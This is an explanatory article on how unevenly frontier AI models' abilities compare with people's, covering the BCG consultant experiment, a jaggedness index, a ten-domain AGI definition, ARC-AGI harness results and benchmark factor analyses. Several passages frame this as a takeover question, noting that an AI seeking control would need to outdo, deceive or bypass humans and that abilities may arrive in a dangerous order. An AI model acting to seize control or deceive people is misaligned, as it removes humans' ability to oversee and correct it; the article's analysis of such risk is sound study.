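# Jagged capabilities inside a single general AI model, and what they mean for AI takeover

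## What does it mean to say that one AI model is jagged?

An AI model is jagged when its ability, compared with people's, varies widely from task to task. The word applies especially to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. These models write software, prove theorems and answer doctoral-level science questions, but they also fail at things most people find easy. Jaggedness matters for AI safety because an AI system would probably need several abilities at once to take control from humans, and a jagged system may have some of them long before the others.

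GPT-6.2 Astra is a current example of a jagged model. OpenAI released it in November 2026, and the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for users' hardest projects. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it first on a test of scientific research workflows and second on a set of hard physics problems. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from users, including a man who finished a mathematics project with Astra after two months of work with a rival model. Mowshowitz himself complains that Astra has great trouble working out what the user wants it to do, which a new office assistant usually gets right.

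Those are impressions, but Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, published in April, includes a measured failure. According to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), the index describes a leading model that solved graduate physics questions but read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Later models may well read clocks better.

### Models, training and agents

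A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers feed the network stretches of text with the next word missing. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he "deserved". With the last word missing, the network should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

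The network predicts tokens, which can be words, parts of words or any other symbols. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trains a small model on a sliding-tile puzzle instead of prose. Each solved puzzle becomes a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The sentence has sixteen tokens for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop once the tiles are in order. Predicting the next token in such a sentence means choosing the next move. One training procedure can therefore produce skills that look unrelated.

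Developers then train the model further. Human workers pick the better of several answers, and developers train the model towards their choices. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. When a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can repeat this an enormous number of times. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, credits it with the rapid progress in mathematics and programming.

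An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Toner describes Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for staff. Claude chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. But it also passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, gave out a payment address it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up their cost.

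Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items. A model's capability profile is its set of benchmark scores on separate abilities. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, such as average adults or experts, on the same tasks. An ability far above the baseline is a peak, and one far below it is a gap. The floor is the model's lowest level across all abilities. Mitchell warns that a good score can mislead. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had been trained on the earlier ones.

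AI takeover means an AI system gaining control against humans' wishes, in a way they cannot reverse. Writers often describe the route to takeover as a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to dominate all others. Neither definition specifies which abilities the system would need or how evenly developed those abilities would have to be.

### From Moravec's paradox to "Jagged AGI"

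In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could beat people at some demanding tasks yet struggle with seemingly basic ones. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) summarises his explanation, which is that high-level reasoning needs relatively little computation and low-level perception needs far more. In Moravec's day, a chess program and a robot's vision system were separate machines. The contrast later appeared within a single model, GPT-3, which could handle complex language tasks but could not reliably do simple arithmetic.

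The word "jagged" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in September 2023, reports the results. Each of the 758 BCG consultants in the study first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

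About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was useful for this kind of work, so the task lay "inside the frontier". Graders marked the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged about 4.4, and GPT-4 added 1.3 points, or 1.5 for those who also got the introduction. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. The average gain in quality is 32% in the journal version. The 40% figure that *AI and jobs* (2025) repeats comes from the working paper.

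The other 373 consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes that GPT-4 tended to miss, although a spreadsheet seemed to hold everything the consultants needed. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand. The share was 70.6% among those who had GPT-4 and 60% among those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

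The consultants with AI did finish sooner, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates whether the time saved made up for the lost accuracy. Those who had the introduction saved 11.5 minutes and lost 24.5 percentage points of accuracy. They saved time overall only if somebody could find and fix a wrong answer in less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes, compared with 37.7 minutes for the whole task without AI.

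The experiment establishes less about models in general than its fame suggests. Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised both tasks in pretests until one was within GPT-4's abilities and the other was not, so the result shows that such pairs of tasks exist, but not how common they are. They acknowledge that they had only one task outside GPT-4's abilities. They also measured people working with the model, and part of the loss came from consultants who trusted it too much. The brand case is not evidence of what 2026 models can do.

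Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, moved the idea from workers to the model itself. In a post on 25 July 2024, he used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that can solve complex mathematics problems but get it wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed. Three minutes after the post, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the BCG experiment, pointed out that his team had already written of a "jagged frontier", and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it.

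In April 2025 Mollick described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full breadth of human abilities, but on Mollick's view a system can be general and still have large gaps. He considered the two models superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, yet unreliable enough that users often needed human expertise to find out where they failed.

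### Three meanings of the word

As the term spread, it came to cover three things that are easy to confuse. In the strict sense, jaggedness describes how one model's abilities, compared with people's, vary across tasks. Toner gives an example from 2024, when the best models answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to work out whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

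People also call the field jagged because rival models are good at different things. In the November 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on robotics, with 79 points to 75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while Fable leads on factual knowledge and on the overall index. These differences matter to buyers and could matter for safety if one model made up for another's weaknesses, but they do not measure how uneven either model's abilities are compared with human abilities.

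Finally, a model may be called jagged because it gets the same task right on one occasion and wrong on the next. Mitchell recounts a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The size of the fruit doesn't affect the total, but every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Reliability is the proper name for how consistently a model succeeds at a task it can do. It matters most on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin hours of work.

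A single score often doesn't show whether a model has a gap in its abilities or is unreliable. A model that reads clocks correctly half the time might misread the same half of all clock faces on every attempt, or it might read each face correctly on about half of its attempts. A user could work around the unreliability by asking several times and taking the most common answer, provided the wrong answers vary, but this wouldn't help with the gap.

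### Are people not uneven too?

A fine pianist may be hopeless at algebra, and nobody calls her jagged, so perhaps an AI model's unevenness lies in how people measure it. People rank tasks by how hard they find them, and any system with a different history will look jagged on that ranking. Karpathy's description is open to this objection because it relies on a human measure. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, reports that he wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, in both cases "by human standards".

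Morris and colleagues reply that a model should be compared with a population. For each task, they take the average score of a representative group of adults, or of experts, and measure how far above or below it the model scores. Averaging evens out any one person's unusual mix of talents. The more a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the group's, the more jagged it is, and a model with the same pattern counts as smooth. They also propose a jaggedness index that combines these differences into a single number.

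The reply settles what the word means, but it makes jaggedness a relation between a model and a group of people, not a property of the model alone. Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". The model's profile changes if the comparison group is experts instead of average adults. It also changes with the model's tools. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with standard supporting software and 100% with an alternative set-up that the testers call a provider adapter.

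The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection, because the pianist too would show peaks and gaps if she were compared with the same population average. To show that a model is more uneven than a person, researchers would have to compute the same measure for individual people. Mitchell gives a different reason to think the contrast is real. She observes that in humans, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, so someone who wins mathematics olympiads can be trusted to add up a shopping bill, but that this isn't true of AI. She doesn't measure how much weaker the link is in models.

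For the question of takeover, though, it is right to compare an AI system's abilities with those of humans. A system that sought control would have to outdo people, deceive them or manage without them, and each of these depends on how its abilities compare with theirs.

### Persistence and order

Individual gaps in a model's abilities do close, whether or not the overall unevenness persists. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago OpenAI was delighted when a model scored 55% on school word problems, a test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the company's top model easily passed the same test, and in October 2026 the newspaper credited an internal OpenAI model with solving several hundred open problems.

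Mollick nevertheless expects jaggedness to last. In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he points out that language models can't learn new tasks on the job and remember them permanently. He also presents the opposing view of the writer Tomas Pueyo, that AI ability is growing quickly while human ability stays mostly fixed, so AI will end up above the human level even at the things it is relatively bad at. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model can stay very uneven while its weakest abilities rise above the human level. From then on, its remaining weaknesses would give people little protection. For takeover, it matters whether some abilities stay below human level, and for how long.

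Jaggedness may also mean that dangerous abilities arrive at different times. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may lack the breadth to carry out complex plans without human help, and so arguably poses a lower risk of loss of control than a smooth one. They present this as a question for future research, and add that great skill at coding or science combined with poor awareness of context could raise the risk of accidents and misuse. Toner argues that forecasters should pay more attention to the order in which abilities appear and the time between them, because the order affects who holds power and who can respond. A long gap between a model's first and last dangerous abilities would give governments and developers time to act, unless the model could use the abilities it had to make up for the ones it lacked.

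## How uneven are today's models compared with people?

To measure how uneven a model is, researchers have to give it and people the same tasks, then choose a rule for comparing the results. The choice of rule makes a large difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is much smoother than the model it replaced by one calculation, while GPT-5 is slightly more jagged than GPT-4 by another.

### The jaggedness index

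The index that Morris and colleagues propose starts by putting every task on a common scale. Raw scores won't do, because 13 correct answers in a mathematics competition and 41% on a set of visual puzzles have no unit in common. So for each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which is roughly the distance between a typical person's score and the average:

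z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

A model with a z-score of 1 scores one standard deviation above the average person. If human scores follow a bell curve, it does better than about 84% of people, and a model with a z-score of 2 does better than about 98%.

Models can be so far above people at some tasks that one score would outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit C. With C = 3, a score 40 standard deviations above or below people counts as 3 or −3. They call this limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest matching it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th (a z-score of 3.1).

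The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

J is 0 (perfectly smooth) when the model is equally far from the human average on every task, whether far above or far below it. The highest possible value of J is C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

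| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two z-scores. This is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's abilities became more even because its visual reasoning improved by about 1.5 standard deviations while its mathematics improved by 0.3.

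But its mathematics score had little room to improve. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is 1.57 above. Any model that gets full marks on both tests has an index of 0.47, however uneven its underlying abilities are. A falling index can mean that the model has become more even, or just that it has reached the maximum scores on the tests.

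The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from entrants to a competition, while the puzzle average comes from ordinary adults. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, another group that compares models with people, uses a human average of 77% for ARC-AGI-1 instead of 64.2%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the puzzle series, reports that two people who tried the benchmark's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. These figures may differ because of the puzzles as well as the people. If 77% replaced 64.2% in the example and nothing else changed, Gemini 3 Pro would be slightly below the average person at visual puzzles, and its index would be 1.19 instead of 0.91.

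Two benchmarks can't represent the breadth of human ability, and another pair could easily give the opposite trend. Morris and colleagues call their figures illustrative and don't endorse either test. For a real profile, they consider using ten to twenty cognitive abilities from psychology, or a catalogue of practical skills, which could range from the 232 work activities in an American occupational database to about 14,000 skills in a European one. They also consider the tasks people use AI for, although these change as the technology spreads. They leave the measurement of real models to later researchers, so the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 illustrates the calculation and is very weak evidence that models are becoming more even.

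### Ten domains of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader profile, using the first kind of list. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and grouping those whose scores tended to rise and fall together. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides that standard into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a model with 100 points, or 100%, counts as AGI.

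The points within each domain are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for working out a hidden rule from examples, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In the adaptation task, the model has to discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether each guess is right. GPT-5 received 7 of the 10 points, losing 2 of the 4 for finding hidden rules and the single point for adaptation.

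| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. With either figure, the total roughly doubled in about two years, but the domain scores didn't become more even. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, because reading and mathematics reached full marks while memory storage stayed at zero. The true increase is probably larger, because the scores show where a model falls short of an educated adult but not how far it exceeds one. Each domain is capped at 10,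 so a model far better than an educated adult at mathematics gets the same mark as one that is only as good.

Memory storage means taking in something new and keeping it. The test items are ordinary requests, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the ending of a novel draft discussed the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of this domain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, since the model has to learn the context again in every new conversation. They point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero here and still be severely limited, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

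Developers can partly make up for a model's poor memory by feeding it very long documents or letting it search a database for what it once knew. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness without fixing it, because long inputs are expensive and don't scale to work that lasts for weeks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is more permissive. It recommends testing how much information a system retains, for how long and how accurately, however it stores that information. An agent that keeps good notes could then get credit for memory even if its underlying network never changes. The choice of test therefore affects the measured gap between models and people. The permissive test seems more relevant to what an AI system could do in the world, because whoever has to deal with the system will care more about whether it remembers than how.

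A strength of the ten-domain approach is that psychologists drew up the list for other purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system can't pass by excelling only in favourable domains, because dropping a domain after seeing the results would mean openly revising the definition. But it separates the theory from the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made in applying it to AI, including how to adapt and weight the tests. A century of research on people doesn't show that hearing should count exactly as much as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Their definition also describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so scoring relies on human judgement and two graders could arrive at different totals.

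A score of 100% represents what Hendrycks and colleagues describe as mastery across all the tested dimensions, not the average score of a measured group. Plenty of educated adults would lose points for mental arithmetic, music or drawing, so part of the gap between GPT-5 and 100% comes from comparing the model with a person who is good at everything. The definition deliberately leaves out physical skill, though this is a large part of what people can do and robots are improving at it too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

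The main problem with the ten-domain score is its age. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Commentators still use these scores because there are no newer ones. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd cites the 57% along with other shortcomings, such as frontier models' inability to finish a Pokémon game made for children. The Pokémon example is already out of date, since OpenAI reported in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.

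Up-to-date rankings, such as the weekly list in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), don't fill the hole, because they compare models only with one another.

### People and models on the same axes

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a comparison that includes much newer models. It relies entirely on existing benchmark scores for models and for nine tiers of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The Lab estimated the underlying abilities that would best explain all of these scores.

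It started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles but do no better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. A single number therefore can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

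The Lab therefore gives every test-taker, human or machine, four abilities, a₁ to a₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a guessing score g, and four weights, w₁ to w₄, which express how much each ability counts on that benchmark. The expected score is:

g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On an exam with four options per question, g is 0.25, so even a test-taker with no relevant ability should score 25%. The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one.

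A computer estimated the weights without the Lab choosing the four abilities in advance. The Lab then named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Position of the best models, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Doctoral-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
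| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, since nobody has run them on frontier models |

The profile fits the ordinary impression of these models. The Lab's four-axis version also predicted held-back scores much better than the single-scale version did, by a margin about thirty times the statistical error. The unevenness is therefore real, but it is less certain what each axis measures.

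The models' lead on the science axis is large. On a set of chemistry questions chosen for their relevance to weapons, experts with doctorates in the field average 43% and the best model scores 81%. The figures are 61% and 88% on the matching biology set, and 81% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. According to the Lab, every model on this axis since 2023 has scored above the human baselines, yet nobody thinks the 2023 models were better at science than human scientists. The questions cover a whole field, while a researcher knows a small part of it well. The Lab concludes that scores on the axis depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do research.

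The human data for the agentic axis is weak. The Lab's table of human results has no entry for any of the three benchmarks that define the axis most clearly. The closest entry is a computer-use test on which people unfamiliar with the software scored 72%. The Lab warns that the human tiers on this axis are based on a handful of measurements. "Level with a skilled generalist" is therefore a loose estimate, and the length of task a model can complete is a more direct measure of the same ability.

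The experts' lead in fluid intelligence depends partly on an assumption. The Lab's table has puzzle scores for average adults and science graduates, but none for domain experts. To estimate the experts' abilities, the Lab therefore assumed that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. That seems plausible for a doctoral-level chemist answering chemistry questions, but it is less obvious that she would be any better than other graduates at coloured-grid puzzles.

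The Lab needed assumptions of this kind because it had so little data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the Lab fitted the formula without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs still gave different results after the Lab added the ordering of the human tiers. They produced a single set only after it also added a weak assumption that each new model in a family improves on the last.

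Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six and explained the scores equally well. The table shows results from the six. In the other four, the best models are still below the average adult in fluid intelligence and close to passing every tier of people, including experts, at agentic work. The science result holds in all ten runs, but a few more human test scores could change the positions on the other two axes.

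The Lab extends recent trends to estimate that models will match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the best human performers by mid-2028. It estimates that they will surpass committees of experts at agentic work by mid-2027. The 95% ranges extend several years past these dates. Models could remain just as jagged even if these forecasts come true.

### Closing a gap: the ARC puzzles

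ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, looks for tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize often describes the human score as 100%. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that this means between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it, not that one person could solve them all. In the Lab's table, the average test-taker gets 60%.

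The gap on this benchmark closed within months. ARC Prize's 2025 competition ended on 3 November with a best score of 24% among 15,154 entries. In April 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85%, which is 25 points above the average person on a test designed to favour people. The two AI results aren't strictly comparable, because competition entries had to run on a small computing budget (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

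In March 2026, ARC Prize released its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of two-dimensional puzzle games that the player has to figure out by playing. Untrained people can do this, but The Decoder reported at the time that every frontier model scored below 1%. That spring, the best models were better than most people at one ARC benchmark and failed almost completely at another. Some of this unevenness comes from how ARC Prize picks its tasks. If the designers search for things that current models can't do, they will find some, and including their latest benchmark will make a model's profile look more jagged.

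Since then, scores on ARC-AGI-3 have depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize uses two harnesses, and their results can't be compared with each other. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

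On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, two months before GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. These scores are comparable because they use the same harness, and they show a very fast rise that still leaves a gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000 instead of $26,000. Many news outlets mistakenly compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

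ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of special software. When ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that people had written for one game, the model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had in effect solved the puzzle themselves. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no knowledge of the games. It only lets the model keep track of what it has already thought and tried, which any human player does without help.

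Memory matters more here than extra reasoning. The Next Web points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at full reasoning. OpenAI had found much the same in July, when it tripled GPT-5.6's scores by keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

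This suggests that much of the apparent reasoning gap was a gap in memory, which agrees with the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storage. The match isn't exact, since their test items involve remembering things for days and a puzzle game ends much sooner. But the result shows that developers can close a gap in weeks by changing the supporting software, without changing the model itself.

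OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity. He based this on Astra needing fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that the model wrote down the rules of each game as short logical statements in its own shorthand. The claim of parity fits the adapter result well but is premature for the Standard harness.

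### Raising a peak: FrontierMath

Models' strongest abilities are improving along with their weakest, so models are not necessarily becoming more even. Mathematics is the clearest case of a strong ability improving. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult unpublished problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

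Epoch corrected the problems in between. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, it published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Some early models may have lost marks for correct answers, but if Tier 4 had a similar error rate, this could explain less than half of a rise of more than 90 points.

There is a human result for FrontierMath, but not for Tier 4. Forty people, a mix of exceptional mathematics students and specialists, worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access and collectively solved 35% of the problems they were given. They would surely have solved more with more time, so we can't tell from this result how far models are ahead of mathematicians. But a score of 98% on harder problems is clearly far above what most experts could do in an afternoon.

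Over roughly the same period, models gained about 60 points on ARC-AGI-2, where they had been weak, and about 90 on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the best models were already better at math than most people. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, and nobody has published the human averages and standard deviations needed to convert both to z-scores. The evidence supports the claim that models are improving in both their weak and strong areas, but it doesn't establish that the gap between those areas is shrinking.

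Further progress at the peak will be harder to measure, because a model that scores 98% on a test has little room to improve. The remaining problems are ones that no mathematician has solved. The human average and standard deviation on these are both zero, so calculating a z-score would mean dividing by zero. Morris and colleagues' limit avoids this by counting any success as a 3, but solving a minor open question would then count as much as solving a famous one.

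## If abilities are uneven, why do test scores rise together?

A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming, science questions and office work too. Benchmarks with little in common rank models in a similar order, and a single number can summarise most of the differences between models. This at first seems to conflict with jaggedness, because if one underlying ability drove all the scores, we might expect a model to be good at everything or bad at everything.

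### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Researchers who compare benchmarks often rank the models from best to worst on each benchmark and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the lists are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Epoch AI calculated the correlation for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks (it also gives the number as 15) and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A ranking of models on a coding test therefore predicts their ranking in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test would.

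Principal component analysis extends this from pairs of benchmarks to the whole set. The researcher first converts the scores on each benchmark to z-scores, as in the jaggedness index, but relative to other models instead of people. A computer then gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores to get one number per model. It chooses the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible, within a fixed limit on the weights' overall size. This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second component captures as much of the remaining differences as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and later components do the same in turn.

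A component's share of the variance is the proportion of all the differences in scores that it accounts for. If each of K benchmarks has the same correlation r with every other, the first component's share is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If 12 benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 1/12 of the variance in scores, or about 8%. If they correlate at 0.79, it explains 81%. A large first component therefore restates the high correlations and isn't independent evidence of a common ability.

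Researchers call the first component a general factor when it is large and all its weights are positive. The idea goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many studies use a related method, factor analysis, which separates out variation specific to a single benchmark, such as measurement noise. These studies often report a factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, which isn't directly comparable with a share of the total variance.

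### How much one number explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest of the recent estimates, with the first component explaining about half the variance in scores. The share may be lower because Epoch's set of tests is unusually varied, with video, computer-use and game-playing tests alongside the usual exams.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 models on 163 tasks and found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in scores. Most of the tasks were short, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models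 and 10 benchmarks.

The newest data is in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analyses a copy of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026. On that date, 96 entries had scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks, and the first component explained 79.4% of the total variance. Some entries are the same model at different effort settings, but the general factor became stronger when Zhu kept only one entry per model.

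*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people. Test scores are therefore more strongly correlated among AI models than among humans.

Krumdick and colleagues use this regularity to predict how new models will score. They describe each model by a general ability and two narrower ones. From a new model's answers to 16 questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The hardest model to predict was a small version of Qwen2-Math, which specialises in mathematics.

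The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same regularity. Its purpose is to compare models that have never taken the same tests, because old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop using them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predict the score as:

S(α × (C − D))

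S is again an S-shaped curve, and α controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, and the best available models improved by about 0.55 a year. The published index uses the same method with a more readable scale.

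Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, and their prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that involves images. Epoch's component analysis shows a similar pattern, with a second component that gives high weights to tests of agents and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the profile as Claude's from these weights, and the five models that score highest on the component are all Claude models. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". It is only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

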